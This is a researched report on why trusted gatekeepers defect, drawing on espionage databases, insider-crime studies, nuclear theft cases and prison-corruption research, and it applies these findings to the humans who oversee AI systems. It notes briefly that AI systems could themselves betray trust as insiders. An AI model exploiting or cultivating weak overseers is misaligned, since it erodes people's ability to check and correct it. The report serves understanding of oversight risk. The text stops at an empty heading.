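# Why trusted gatekeepers defect, and what that implies for people who oversee AI

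## Gatekeepers, defection and the kinds of evidence

Prisons, intelligence agencies and other secure institutions rely on people who decide what may cross a barrier. For example, a prison officer decides whether a parcel goes onto the wing, and a records clerk decides who sees a file. Institutions screen these people before hiring them and then mostly trust them. Some of them later smuggle goods, leak or sell information, or ignore breaches by others. Researchers have studied for decades how this happens, mostly among spies and prison staff, and the question now has practical importance for organisations that put people in charge of checking AI systems.

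Hardly any of the people who betrayed such posts seem to have taken the job in order to do so. *The Resource Exfiltration Project* (Jaros, Rhyner and colleagues, 2019) examined 83 people convicted of removing material from the US Department of Defense without authority, and found no evidence in 74 cases that the person had chosen a career or job for that purpose. Some of the other nine may also have joined honestly, because that category included people who turned down promotions to keep their access. The study relied on press and court records, which may not reveal such a motive, but interviews point the same way. US intelligence agencies questioned imprisoned spies for Project Slammer, and according to the Intelligence Community Staff's *Project SLAMMER Interim Report* (1990), the idea of spying almost always came to them after they already held a position of trust.

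Few of them were deranged, either. Jaros and colleagues compared each person's behaviour before arrest with the US government's 13 guidelines for deciding who may hold a security clearance. The guideline on psychological conditions applied to 18 of the 83, and in nine cases a mental health professional had judged that a condition might impair the person's judgement or reliability. Those counts are probably too low, because newspapers and court papers seldom include medical histories.

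In *The Psychology of Espionage*, an article that the CIA published, Wilder (2017) lists a dysfunctional personality as one of three conditions for espionage, along with a personal crisis and an easy opportunity. Wilder writes that spies often show pathological traits such as thrill seeking or a sense of entitlement. This is a real but limited qualification, because a sense of entitlement is far from losing touch with reality, and plenty of people with the same traits never spy. According to the CIA's *Understanding Espionage*, the original research proposal for Project Slammer, the psychologists who screened the agency's applicants observed that a number of spies had looked unremarkable beside their peers and that circumstances seemed to have triggered their spying. Wilder also writes that spying appears to the person who starts it as "a logical decision to solve a problem", or as the only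 way out of a painful situation.

### The terms

A *gatekeeper* is a person whose job is to decide what may pass a barrier, such as the officer who searches bags at a prison's staff entrance. *Insider* is a broader term for anyone with authorised access who could use it to cause harm, knowingly or not. A cleaner with a pass to the server room is an insider but not a gatekeeper, because the cleaner doesn't decide what goes in or out.

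Writers disagree about how broadly to define "insider". In *Defining Insider Threats*, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) counts harm that an insider does "wittingly or unwittingly", including through complacency or accident. Martin and Mercer (2025), in *I'm Sorry Dave*, define an insider as someone who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways, which excludes a cleaner who has not yet done so. Allen, Parsons and colleagues, in *Examining Best Practices in Threat Assessment from an Insider Threat Perspective*, found that definitions have widened from employees and contractors with access to a computer network to anyone who has or had access to an organisation's assets. The wide sense suits the study of gatekeepers best because it includes people who have done nothing wrong yet, when an institution can still do something about them.

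*Defection* is knowingly acting against the institution's interests while still holding its trust and access. Overseas support agents of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase defected when they took bribes from criminals to steal customer data. SecurityInfoWatch's *Why CISA's New Insider Threat Guidance Is a Call to Action* puts the cost of the breach at $400 million. A *lapse* is a failure of vigilance without any intent to act against the institution. It would be a lapse if an officer at the staff entrance, near the end of a double shift, waved through a familiar colleague without noticing that the colleague was carrying a banned phone. If the officer knew about the phone, it would be defection, but footage from a camera over the door would look the same in both cases.

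A gatekeeper can therefore defect by doing nothing. The prison service in England and Wales defines corruption as abusing a position of authority or trust for one's own benefit or somebody else's. Barrington, Silverman and Hutton (2021), in *Corruption in UK Prisons*, point out that its policy covers turning a blind eye, emotional or sexual gains, and breaking rules for a cause the officer considers noble. The definition doesn't require greed. The line between a defection and a lapse is sometimes unclear. Allen and colleagues give the example of an employee who looks up a client's contact details to ask the client out. The employee wishes the company no harm, and may never have thought about its interests, but knows that the access was for something else. Most people would call that a small defection, but the case would be harder if the employee honestly believed that nobody minded.

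An *AI overseer* is a person who reviews, tests, approves or can stop what an AI system does. A software engineer who reads a change that an AI system has drafted, and either accepts it or sends it back, is both an AI overseer and a gatekeeper. Martin and Mercer apply the vocabulary of insiders to AI systems that might themselves betray an organisation's trust, rather than to the people who oversee those systems.

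### What "without obvious irrationality" means

Saying that people defect without obvious irrationality means only that each step is understandable given what the person wanted, believed and risked at the time. The whole course may still be ruinous, and many defections look mad in hindsight because the person lost a career, a pension and often years of freedom for a modest sum or an affair.

Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who sold secrets to the Soviet KGB, named the Soviet officials who were secretly working for the United States. Wilder describes the choice of names as calculated, because those officials were the people best placed to warn Washington that the CIA had a mole. Ames did not expect the KGB to arrest them all in a rush, but it did. Nearly all of them died, and the sudden losses set off the hunt that ended in his life sentence. Ames later told the *New York Times* that, had he known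 about the arrests in advance, he would have sold the names one at a time or not at all. His reasoning is appalling, but each step is understandable. He was caught because he was wrong about how the KGB would behave.

The claim does not require that the person weighed costs against benefits. Ames did, but the men the Slammer team interviewed mostly described something vaguer, in which their options kept narrowing until espionage seemed reasonable. Frow-Jones's literature review *Prison staff wrongdoing* (April 2026) similarly warns against assuming that prison officers decide by weighing costs against benefits, or that their personal circumstances alone explain what they do, because the organisation around them also matters.

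Hindsight can make nearly any step seem understandable, and an account of defection built on understandable steps would explain nothing if it fitted everyone. It does exclude some people, such as those who act on a delusion. People who want the danger itself are borderline cases. William Kampiles, a former CIA watch officer, spoke of a small part of himself that wanted something "almost suicidal", and Wilder describes psychopathic offenders who take foolish risks for the pleasure of fooling someone. An observer can name such people's motives but could also reasonably call them irrational, so the account fits them badly.

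### Case databases

Nobody has followed a large, representative group of guards through their careers to see which ones defect. Researchers rely instead on databases of known cases, studies of prison staff, and economic models with laboratory experiments.

The best-known databases come from the Defense Personnel and Security Research Center, which the US Department of Defense set up in 1986 after the exposure of John Walker's spy ring in the Navy. Herbig's *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans* (2017) used the centre's files on 209 Americans involved in espionage or related offences between 1947 and 2015. The material came mainly from newspapers, magazines, biographies and other published works. Besides people convicted of espionage, the files include people who fled, killed themselves before trial or negotiated a lesser charge. Jaros and colleagues at the same centre built a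 codebook of 392 variables. Two researchers coded each case separately, and a third settled their disagreements.

The procedure is careful, but the source material is patchy. Marital status was unknown for 42 of the 83 people in the study by Jaros and colleagues, and education for 39. The coders entered "no children" whenever the sources mentioned none, so some of the 58 people recorded as childless very likely had children. Motives are even harder to establish, because coders must infer them from what journalists, prosecutors and defendants put on record after the arrest, when everyone involved had a reason to tell the story in a particular way. Interviewing the offenders helps somewhat, but the planners of Project Slammer expected some prisoners to mislead them and proposed checking their answers against the memories of spouses and co-workers.

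A more serious difficulty, which Wilder concedes, is that experts can study only the spies who were arrested. Who gets caught depends on luck, carelessness and the choices of investigators. For example, 28 of the 83 people in the study by Jaros and colleagues had dealt at some point with an undercover agent or asset. Prosecutors also shape the sample. Herbig notes that since 2001 they have much more often charged people with acting as an unregistered foreign agent, which requires less proof of intent than the espionage laws do. We can only guess how many people got away, but 11 of the 79 careers that Jaros and colleagues could date lasted more than ten years before the arrest, so it is plausible that others lasted until retirement.

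The databases also lack a comparison group. Of 83 offenders, 18 matched the guideline on psychological conditions, but we can't infer much about risk from that without knowing how many of their loyal colleagues would have matched it too. Wilder acknowledges this. In 1984 and 1985, two record years, the authorities arrested 20 people for espionage, out of millions with access to top secret material. When the base rate (the share of a workforce that is defecting) is that low, most people who show a warning sign will be innocent, even if most spies show it too.

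### Prison research

Studies of prisons get closer to daily working life. Researchers can interview serving staff, hand out anonymous surveys and read disciplinary files, so they have some chance of seeing the small steps that come before a crime.

Frow-Jones found little direct research on wrongdoing by prison staff, and could point to only one empirical study devoted to corruption among them, an American doctoral thesis from 1981. England and Wales had no independent research on the subject before the project for which Frow-Jones wrote the review. Scholars have paid more attention to boundary violations, conduct that blurs or breaks the professional distance between staff and the people they guard. But many of the American studies use the same set of data from Texas prisons, and one researcher, Robert Worley, wrote or co-wrote many of them. Agreement among several of those papers may therefore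 amount to one finding about Texas. Frow-Jones still considers them relevant elsewhere, which seems fair as long as they aren't counted as independent confirmations.

Official records do not fill the gap. Barrington and colleagues list the basic questions an analyst would ask about corruption in any sector, including what forms it takes, how common it is and whether countermeasures have worked. They conclude that nobody can answer any of them for UK prisons. A leaked police report of 2006 put the number of corrupt prison staff in England and Wales at 1,000 or more, and the number of staff relationships with prisoners that broke the rules at over 500. Figures that Frow-Jones obtained from the Ministry of Justice show 49 prison officers under investigation for such relationships in 2023/24. The two relationship counts come from different years and measure different things, since an investigation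 starts only when somebody notices. The tenfold gap between them therefore doesn't establish the true rate, but it shows that a researcher's estimate could depend heavily on which record they use.

Disciplinary files contain only what someone was willing to report. Frow-Jones's *Prison staff*, a later study of two men's prisons, found that fear of discipline, fear of retaliation by colleagues and a belief that reporting would change nothing could make it easier to ignore misconduct. Anonymous surveys can capture what the files miss, but only if people admit to things that could get them fired.

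### Economic models and experiments

Economists start with a model of what a guard would gain from a bribe, what the guard would lose if caught and how likely discovery is, then work out when taking the bribe is worthwhile. Experimenters can turn such a model into a game in which one volunteer plays the briber and another the official, both for real money. They can then change one thing, such as the risk of detection, while keeping everything else the same. Researchers can't do this with case files, because many things differ at once between real cases.

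The experiments don't reproduce the conditions of a prison wing. Volunteers, often students, typically play for modest sums against strangers, and none of them risks a jail sentence. A real officer may have spent months working around the same prisoners. Theoretical models usually assume that a person compares gains and losses, so they are a poor guide to how often real guards do so.

Martin and Mercer call the evidence on the origins of insider risk "flimsy", which seems fair. Allen and colleagues report that even the field's foundational model, the "critical pathway", has had only limited testing. The pathway runs from personal weaknesses through stress and troubling behaviour to a hostile act. But spy cases, interviews with prison staff and a controlled experiment have different flaws as evidence, so a mechanism that appears in all three deserves much more confidence than one supported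 by only one of them.

### Who oversees AI

The people who oversee AI do different jobs. Some approve or refuse individual actions proposed by an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own), such as making a payment or deleting a file. Engineers review code that AI systems have written. Safety testers look for dangerous behaviour before a release, incident investigators reconstruct what happened after something goes wrong, and executives decide whether to release a system. Their loyalty and attention both matter, because the people who rely on a check rarely repeat it. An executive deciding on a release would get the same clean report from a tester who was paid to leave out a bad result as from one who was too tired to notice it.

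## What records of insider cases show about motives and recruitment

Herbig's study of American spies supports only parts of the familiar story in which a foreign agent finds someone weak or greedy and then bribes or blackmails them. Herbig sorted the 209 people in the files of the Defense Personnel and Security Research Center (PERSEREC) by the year they began spying: 68 started between 1947 and 1979, 74 in the 1980s and 67 between 1990 and 2015. The authorities caught John Walker in 1985, but he belongs to the first group because he had been spying for 20 years by then.

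### Motives

Coders read the published material on each person and recorded one or more motives. If they found several, they judged which was the main one. Among their labels, *divided loyalties* means a commitment to another country or cause that the person put before the United States. *Disgruntlement* is a feeling of betrayal, disappointment or resentment, usually about work. *Ingratiation* means spying to please or help someone whose good opinion matters to the spy, such as a lover, a friend or the intelligence officer handling them. *Recognition* is a wish for reward or admiration for one's talents.

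The percentages below are each motive's share of all the motives that the coders recorded for a group. The last column counts people.

| Motive | Began 1947–1979 | Began 1980–1989 | Began 1990–2015 | People who began 1990–2015 (of 67) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 41% | 45% | 28% | 37 |
| Divided loyalties | 17% | 14% | 22% | 30 |
| Disgruntlement | 17% | 17% | 15% | 20 |
| Ingratiation | 6% | 9% | 16% | 22 |
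| Recognition | 2% | 5% | 13% | 18 |
| Thrills | 10% | 8% | 4% | 5 |
| Coercion | 7% | 2% | 2% | 2 |

These percentages are shares of all the motives recorded, so someone who spied for money and out of resentment counts twice. Herbig's executive summary mistakenly treats them as shares of people when it gives money as a motive for 28% of the recent group. Money was a motive for 37 of the 67 people who began spying since 1990, or 55%, compared with 60% of those who began before 1980 and 78% of those who began in the 1980s. Money is therefore only slightly less common as a motive than it was before 1980, and the 1980s look like the exception.

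Most of the apparent fall from 41% to 28% comes from coders recording more motives per person, an average of 2.0 for people who began since 1990, compared with 1.5 for those who began before 1980. Recent spies may have had more mixed motives, or their cases may have left more material for coders to read. The data can't separate the two explanations.

Spying for money alone has become much less common. Money was the only motive for 20 of the 68 people who began spying before 1980, but for only seven of the 67 who began since 1990. Divided loyalties have become a more common motive. They were the only or main motive for 24 people in the recent group, compared with 25 for money. Immigration alone doesn't explain this increase, because 13 of the 30 recent spies with divided loyalties were American by birth.

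Ingratiation and recognition have grown fastest, but mostly as additional motives. Since 1990, ingratiation has been a motive for 22 people and the main motive for seven of them. Recognition has been a motive for 18 and the main motive for one.

The case of Gregg Bergersen, a weapons analyst at the Pentagon, shows how such motives combine. In 2006 he met Tai Shen Kuo, a Louisiana businessman who was secretly collecting information for a Chinese official. Kuo took Bergersen to restaurants, paid for his gambling in Las Vegas and offered him a partnership in a consulting firm Kuo said he was setting up in Taiwan. Kuo first asked for publicly available reports and later for classified ones. Bergersen believed everything was going to Taiwan. The FBI filmed Kuo tucking a bundle of banknotes into Bergersen's shirt pocket.

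Herbig ranks money first among Bergersen's motives, followed by a wish to please a generous friend and, "perhaps equally important," the career that Kuo had promised him. In court, Bergersen denied acting for money and blamed alcohol and gambling. Herbig concedes that the ranking is subjective, and another coder could reasonably have put the career first.

Even a motive that seems plain can hide another. Aldrich Ames wanted $50,000 to pay his debts, but he later told an interviewer that the money mattered because it meant he was not a failure. Herbig's coders worked from published accounts, so they could seldom identify underlying motives like this one.

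The kinds of cases have also changed. Classic espionage, passing secrets to a foreign government, makes up 94% of the cases that began before 1980 but 78% of those that began since 1990. The rest of the recent cases are leaks to the press, breaches of export controls, theft of trade secrets and work as an unregistered foreign agent. Herbig attributes the rise in divided loyalties partly to this wider range of cases, along with easier travel and communication and more people with foreign ties in sensitive jobs. The wider range may also explain some of the rise in ingratiation and recognition as motives. John Kiriakou, for example, gave journalists the names of CIA officers, and Herbig describes him as someone who enjoyed being an expert source and got carried away.

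Not all of these people were gatekeepers, or even insiders in the usual sense. Of those who began since 1990, 44% held no current security clearance. They relied on accomplices, memory, theft or papers kept from an earlier job, and some passed on unclassified information.

### Who made the first move

Most of the spies volunteered. Herbig could classify how 66 of the people who began spying since 1990 got started. Of these, 39 approached a recipient themselves, and someone else recruited the other 27. Volunteers made up about half of those who began before 1980 and 64% of those who began in the 1980s. They usually contacted a foreign embassy, even though the press had widely reported that the FBI watches the entrances of embassies that spies are likely to contact.

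Who recruits spies has changed more than the share of spies who are recruited. Before 1980, foreign intelligence services brought in 26 of 33 recruits. Since 1990 they have brought in 16 of 27, while friends recruited eight and relatives three, so about 40% of recent recruits were approached by someone they already knew. These categories overlap somewhat, because a foreign service can work through a friend. Kuo met another of his sources, the retired Air Force officer James Fondren, at a country club they both belonged to. Kuo became the only client of Fondren's consulting business and paid between $800 and $1,500 for each report, which he then passed to China.

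Blackmail is rare in these files. Coercion of any kind was a motive for seven people who began spying before 1980, two who began in the 1980s and two who began later, and it has not been anyone's main motive since 1980. Herbig attributes the decline to the fall of the Berlin Wall, after which communist governments could no longer threaten relatives trapped in Eastern Europe, and to the growing acceptance of homosexuality, which weakened threats to expose it. Both changes must have helped, but they can't be the whole explanation, because most of the drop came before the Wall fell. With counts this small, some of it could also be chance. The coders were recording why people spied, so they might not have recorded a threat as a motive if it only kept someone from stopping.

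Spying has also paid badly. Herbig knew what 50 of the 67 people who began spying since 1990 were paid, and 34 of them (68%) received nothing. Three received between $100,000 and $1 million, and nobody received more. Among those who began before 1980 and whose payments Herbig knew, only 35% went unpaid, and three became millionaires.

Some of the unpaid spies wanted money, however. Across all periods, 94 people received nothing, and the authorities caught 46 of them before they could hand anything over. Another 24 acted for a country or a cause and did not ask for payment. Jeffrey Charlton, an engineer at Lockheed, was one of those who wanted money but received none. He resented the terms of his early retirement in 1989, took a cache of Navy documents home and offered them for $100,000 to buyers who turned out to be the FBI.

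The high proportion of volunteers may partly reflect how spies get caught. A volunteer has to find a buyer, and may telephone an embassy that the FBI is monitoring or approach an undercover agent. A professional recruiter can choose a safe meeting place and teach the new spy how to avoid attention. If recruits are harder to catch, the files undercount them. The 1980s are consistent with this explanation, since many young servicemen volunteered then and the authorities stopped 39% of the decade's spies before they passed anything. We can reasonably conclude that people often start without a recruiter, but not that recruiters matter less than the percentages suggest.

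### Personal crises

A table in an appendix to Herbig's study covers what was happening in people's lives during the six months before they began spying. A person can appear in more than one row.

| Circumstance before the spying began | People | Share of the 209 |
|---|---|---|
| Trouble with debt | 68 | 33% |
| Greed or a wish for money | 36 | 17% |
| Financial irresponsibility | 22 | 11% |
| Marital problems | 20 | 10% |
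| Start of an extramarital affair | 20 | 10% |
| Separation or divorce | 19 | 9% |
| Move to a new place | 13 | 6% |
| Engagement or marriage | 11 | 5% |
| New partner | 10 | 5% |
| Physical separation from a partner | 8 | 4% |
| Death of a relative or close friend | 7 | 3% |
| Radically changed behaviour | 7 | 3% |
| Diagnosis of a terminal illness | 5 | 2% |

Herbig warns that much of this information is missing, so the true figures are probably higher. Several rows depend on what colleagues or friends reported, and people dislike reporting on each other. But journalists who write about a spy after the arrest look for debts and affairs, which they would also find in the lives of many loyal employees.

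In the table, money was a motive for 136 of the 209 people, but only 68 of the 209 had recorded trouble with debt. So at least half of those motivated by money had no recorded debt problem. An employer that checked only for debt would have missed them, unless the sources left out many debts.

Herbig also borrows another researcher's idea that espionage builds up in two stages. A problem grows for months until the person is close to breaking point, and then something smaller triggers the act, such as one more lawyer's bill during an expensive divorce. The coders looked for such triggers and found an immediate financial crisis in 16 cases, a conflict at work or with another person in 16, a separation or divorce in five, and a threat to the person or the family in two. That is at most 39 people, fewer than one in five. The two-stage account is plausible and fits some well-documented cases, but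 these records are too limited to show that it is typical.

### Fraud, sabotage and other insider crimes

Most insiders who break the law are not spies. The CERT National Insider Threat Center, at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, collects cases from American businesses and government bodies. The institute's *Malicious Insiders by Motive, Collusion, Recruitment, and Disgruntlement* (2019) covers about 1,100 people who committed fraud, sabotage, theft of intellectual property or misuse of systems. Outsiders recruited or induced 157 of them (14.0%). At least one outsider colluded with 238 (21.3%), and another insider colluded with 128 (11.5%). The researchers found no collusion in 683 cases and could not tell in 123.

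In these records, 238 insiders colluded with outsiders, and outsiders recruited 157 insiders. If all 157 colluded with the outsiders who recruited them, then at least 81 insiders had an outside partner who, as far as the records show, did not recruit them. Some of these insiders presumably sought out the partner themselves. The presence of an outside accomplice is therefore weak evidence that the accomplice started the collusion.

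The Centre for the Protection of National Infrastructure (CPNI), a government body that advised on security, produced Britain's main study in 2013. The National Protective Security Authority (NPSA) now publishes material from it. According to NPSA, 76% of the cases were "self-initiated" and 6% were deliberate infiltration, in which the person sought the job in order to abuse it. The remaining 18% probably includes employees whom an outsider approached after they started work.

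NPSA explains "self-initiated" as seeing an opportunity to exploit one's access once employed, as opposed to joining for that purpose. The term therefore concerns when the intention arose, whereas Herbig's distinction between volunteers and recruits concerns who made the approach. An employee who listened to a friend's proposal after five years in the job would be a recruit in Herbig's study. NPSA's short explanation leaves out the coding rules needed to tell how CPNI would have classified the same person.

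NPSA's *Personnel Security*, a leaflet for employers, describes insiders in the same study as people who had no malicious intent when they joined and "whose loyalties changed after recruitment". This is a stronger claim than the one about opportunity, because a clerk who notices that nobody checks expense claims and starts to pad them may feel as loyal as before.

### Why the figures differ

In Herbig's study, 41% of the people who began since 1990 were recruits, compared with 14.0% in the CERT collection. Disgruntlement was a motive for 30% of Herbig's recent group, while the CERT researchers found signs of it in only 51 people, or 4.6%. Human nature alone cannot explain differences this large.

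Much of the difference in recruitment comes from the type of crime. An accounts clerk can use their access to steal money without help. Most spies need someone to receive the secrets, and foreign governments employ professionals to look for people who have secrets. We should therefore expect more recruits among spies than among fraudsters, even if the two groups had the same characters.

Disgruntlement also varies with the type of crime. Of the 51 disgruntled people in the CERT collection, 34 had sabotaged computer systems. Sabotage usually earns the saboteur nothing, so a grudge is one of the few reasons to do it, whereas someone can embezzle for the money without resenting their employer. A collection with a larger share of sabotage cases would therefore contain more disgruntled people than one made up mostly of frauds.

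The way researchers choose cases also affects what the records show. The CERT figures leave out cases that were dismissed or settled, and most of the rest come from federal criminal courts. They therefore miss resentful employees whose employers quietly dismiss them to avoid publicity. PERSEREC, by contrast, keeps files on some people who were never convicted. CPNI's *Reducing Insider Risk* says the organisation reviewed cases from the UK and overseas, and it defines an insider as anyone who exploits, or intends to exploit, legitimate access for unauthorised purposes. CPNI's *Insider Misuse of IT Systems* lists illegal lookups among the common forms of computer misuse, along with leaks of sensitive information, sabotage, fraud and helping outsiders break into a network. An illegal lookup, such as an official checking a neighbour's record, would seldom reach an American federal court.

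The two studies also coded cases differently. Herbig's team recorded each person's motives, including secondary ones, from published accounts that often describe a spy's resentments at length. The CERT researchers recorded whether a person showed signs of being disgruntled. A prosecutor in a fraud case has to prove that the defendant took the money but has little need to mention a quarrel with a manager, so the 4.6% is best treated as a minimum. It also covers only part of the collection, which holds more than 3,000 incidents according to the Software Engineering Institute's *Common Sense Guide to Managing Insider Risk*.

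Despite their differences, in all three sources most of the insiders seem to have begun without a recruiter. Where researchers looked, very few seem to have taken the job in order to betray it. An institution that guards only against infiltrators and foreign recruiters would be preparing for a minority of the cases on record.

### Nuclear facilities

Guards and technicians at nuclear sites are similar to the gatekeepers in this report, but few insider cases at these sites have become public. Camp and Williams, two researchers at Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory, therefore asked whether the patterns found among spies also hold at nuclear sites. In *Preliminary Results from a Comparative Analysis of Counterintelligence and Insider Threat Mitigation*, they began with ten spies of several nationalities who were active between 1941 and 2001. Six of the ten had volunteered,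 and seven were motivated at least partly by money. Most took information they handled in their ordinary work.

In *A New Approach to Insider Threat Mitigation*, Camp and Williams then applied the same list of criteria to seven thefts and acts of sabotage at nuclear and radiological sites. They found that money was the motive in five of the seven. Most of the insiders had started on their own initiative, and most had used their everyday access. They conclude that spy cases are a useful guide to nuclear ones.

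The agreement on percentages is weak evidence for that conclusion. Camp and Williams chose the ten spies with the help of counterintelligence professionals because each case taught a lesson, so the seven-in-ten figure can't be generalised to other spies. The seven nuclear cases come from a collection meant to show that such crimes happen. Three of them took place in the economic crisis that followed the Soviet Union's breakup, when pay had collapsed, so they are a poor guide to behaviour at a well-paid plant.

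Individual cases are more useful, because even one can show that something is possible. Leonid Smirnov, a chemical engineer at a Russian research plant, removed small quantities of highly enriched uranium while his colleagues were out of the room because he wanted to buy a new stove and refrigerator. David Learned Dale, a temporary worker at a plant in North Carolina, stole uranium oxide a few months before his job was due to end, and hoped to take his girlfriend to dinner. Camp and Williams point out that buying things this small would never show up as unexplained wealth. In Herbig's files, by contrast, 44 of the 209 people displayed unexplained wealth while spying.

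Pressure from above also appears in the nuclear cases. A. Kalinovsky, the director of a Russian factory that made radioactive materials, coerced his staff into falsifying customs forms so that one radioactive isotope could leave the country labelled as another. At a different Russian plant, the head of isotope production recruited eight colleagues from several departments to siphon off valuable solution and top up the rest with distilled water. Other workers knew and said nothing, because they saw no other way for their colleagues to earn money.

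Rodney Wilkinson's case shows how hard it can be to sort people into volunteers and recruits. While working on a temporary contract at South Africa's Koeberg nuclear power station, he stole the plans and took them to the African National Congress (ANC), which was fighting the apartheid government. He volunteered the plans, but the idea that he should carry out an attack himself seems to have come from the ANC, which encouraged and trained him. He then returned to Koeberg in a second temporary post and planted mines in the plant.

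Two of the seven cases also show that insiders can go undetected. Staff at Smirnov's plant never noticed the missing uranium, and the authorities arrested him only because of a chance encounter over some stolen batteries. At the Doel 4 plant in Belgium, someone opened an emergency oil valve and concealed it, and investigators have never identified the person.

### How many prison staff are corrupt

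Case files can't show how common corruption is. For prisons in England and Wales, the best-known estimate is still a Metropolitan Police figure, leaked in 2006, of at least 1,000 corrupt staff. In a workforce of 50,000, for example, that would be at least one person in 50. The figure is now 20 years old, and because it was leaked, outsiders have had little chance to check how the police arrived at it.

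If the police estimate was even roughly right, corruption is far more common among prison staff than espionage is among the millions of Americans with security clearances. The police were estimating all corrupt staff, while PERSEREC counts only known spies, but undiscovered spies would have to outnumber known ones many times over for the rates to match. Prison corruption also includes acts such as carrying in a phone, which is much easier than selling military secrets.

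Official figures from recent years are narrower. For instance, the Ministry of Justice's count of prison officers under investigation for inappropriate relationships with prisoners rose from 43 in 2019/20 to 49 in 2023/24. The increase could reflect changes in behaviour, reporting or the number of investigators. The number of investigators has varied a good deal. The government set up a Corruption Prevention Unit for prisons after a review in 2008, closed it in 2011 to save money, and created a new task force in 2019. Fewer investigators will normally find fewer cases, even if staff behaviour stays the same.

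The number of corrupt staff is also a poor measure of the harm they do. David Blakey, who led the 2008 review, confirmed that corrupt staff were one of the main routes by which drugs entered prisons. Ben Crewe, a criminologist who studied drug dealing inside a prison, had concluded two years earlier that staff could bring in larger quantities than could enter by any other route, including visits, the post and packages thrown over the wall. One corrupt officer could therefore supply a whole wing, even if all the other staff there were honest.

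## How routine favours become leverage over a guard

An officer who ends up supplying drugs to a wing may have started by ignoring something trivial, such as a prisoner who lingered on the landing after lock-up. The best-known explanation of how this can happen comes from the American sociologist Gresham Sykes (1956), in *La corrupción de la autoridad y la rehabilitación*, the Spanish translation of an article about a maximum-security state prison with roughly 1,100 inmates. He developed the argument in a book, *The Society of Captives* (1958).

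Sykes found that guards often failed to report offences, told prisoners things they were not supposed to know, neglected basic security and joined in complaints about senior officers. He called this the corruption of authority, although it seldom involved a bribe. He thought bribes were usually unnecessary because subtler influences had already worn away the guard's authority.

### Why officers bargain with prisoners

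The guard in charge of a cell block was one man among hundreds of prisoners and could not force them all to obey. If he kept calling for help, he became a nuisance to managers who never had enough staff. Threats worked badly too, because the prisoners already lived close to the harshest conditions society would allow. He could still use a few punishments, such as solitary confinement or the loss of early release, but using them constantly also made him a burden to his managers, who knew that the prison depended partly on the prisoners' cooperation.

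Yet those same managers judged him by the state of his block, and a noisy, dirty or rebellious block counted against him when they decided on pay and promotion. He therefore needed the prisoners' goodwill but had little to offer in return. One of the best things he could offer, Sykes argued, was to overlook small offences or avoid being where he might discover them. Goodwill also mattered for his safety, because his life might depend on how he had treated the prisoners if they rioted and took him hostage. Guards rarely mentioned this fear to Sykes, though their wives told him about it.

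Sykes called this exchange corruption through reciprocity, and he described two other influences on guards. One was friendship. A guard spent his whole shift within reach of the prisoners and had no office to retreat to. They mocked him if he acted coldly, and they sympathised with him about unreasonable orders from above, which they suffered from too. The other influence was default, in which guards gradually let trusted prisoners take over routine jobs such as writing reports, locking doors and even checking cells during a count. A guard could lose much of his authority this way through laziness or naivety, without meaning to do anyone a favour.

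Enforcing every rule would not solve the problem. Sykes accepted that trivial offences can lead to serious ones, as when an unpaid gambling debt ends in a stabbing, or when prisoners who trade stolen food move on to weapons. But most small offences don't, and an officer who punished all of them would soon lose the cooperation that keeps the wing calm. So the officer has to guess, many times a shift, which ones matter. In *Prison Officers and the Use of Discretion*, Liebling and Price (2003) concluded from research in an English maximum-security prison that flexible use of the rules is central both to the best prison work and to its corruption.

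*Picking battles* (2021), a study based on interviews with 131 officers at four prisons in western Canada, found that officers considered how prisoners, colleagues and supervisors would interpret a decision to enforce a rule or let it go. It points out that official counts of rule-breaking therefore reflect officers' choices as well as prisoners' behaviour. If a wing has few recorded offences, a manager can't tell from the figures whether the prisoners are behaving well or the officers have stopped recording offences.

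Guards can even use favours to keep order. *Ruling by Favors* (2013) describes Norwegian guards who could make only limited use of official punishments. They handed out favours so freely that giving a prisoner no more than his entitlement became a punishment. The prisoners did not oppose this system, and it served the purposes of the formal rules reasonably well. But the guards had to hide it from the prison's administrators, who objected to any departure from those rules. So even where the favours did no obvious harm, the prisoners knew something about the guards that the guards' managers did not.

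Lombardo challenged Sykes's account in the 1980s with data from Auburn prison in New York. Glaser and Fry (1987), in *Corruption of Prison Staff in Inmate Discipline*, objected that Lombardo's statistics were unsuitable for the purpose. They reported support for Sykes from their own work in three Californian prisons and from another team's survey of a federal prison in Texas. This evidence makes it fairly likely that prisoners erode officers' authority in more than one kind of prison, and that reciprocity and default contribute. It doesn't show how many officers go on to smuggle anything. Sykes himself said that nobody knew how far the erosion went, and that it would be hard to find out.

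### From a tolerated breach to a threat

Suppose an officer lets a prisoner finish a phone call after the wing should be locked, since arguing would take longer than the call. Most colleagues would do the same. A tolerated breach like this predicts almost nothing by itself, because nearly every officer allows some.

A week later the prisoner asks for a newspaper, and the officer brings one in. The favour is small, but the officer has now done something for the prisoner, whereas with the phone call he only let something happen. The prisoner returns the favour by warning him that two men on the landing are about to fight. The officer separates them, the shift passes quietly and his manager is pleased. The officer can sincerely believe that the newspaper made the prison safer, and he may be right.

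But bringing in a newspaper is against the rules of this imaginary prison, so the officer asks the prisoner to keep quiet about it. By asking, he reveals that he is afraid of being found out. The prisoner now has *leverage*, which is power over a person that comes from being able to expose something they have done.

Some time later the prisoner asks for a phone charger. If he had asked on the first day, the officer would have refused immediately. Refusing now would offend someone he has come to like and might end the warnings that keep his landing quiet. If he refuses anyway, the prisoner can threaten to report the newspaper. Giving in usually leaves the officer worse off, because he avoids a reprimand over a newspaper by doing something that could get him dismissed, and the prisoner can then threaten to report the charger too.

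Sykes described prisoners using a version of this threat for a more modest purpose. When a lax guard tried to take back control, they might threaten to send his superiors an anonymous note about his past negligence, which was sometimes enough to keep things as they were. So an officer may not discover that anyone has leverage over him until he tries to stop breaking the rules, and by then stopping is riskier for him than continuing.

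A newly assigned guard has no past negligence for prisoners to expose, but he inherits his predecessor's arrangements with them. Sykes wrote that prisoners defend these arrangements with ridicule and aggression, and that breaking an established pattern takes much harsher measures than stopping it at the start would have.

Prisoners may also choose whom to approach. *Discretion as weakness* (Stevens, Schultz and Patterson, 2024) analysed data on correctional officers collected in 2017 and 2018. Officers with more liberal attitudes to discretion had higher odds of reporting that prisoners had approached them to violate boundaries. Female officers had higher odds of an approach aimed at an inappropriate relationship. Prisoners may notice which officers are flexible and try them first. But flexible officers may instead spend more time talking to prisoners, or be more willing to recognise and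 report an approach. The study also concerns attempts by prisoners, and an officer who is approached often may refuse every time.

### Where the boundary lies

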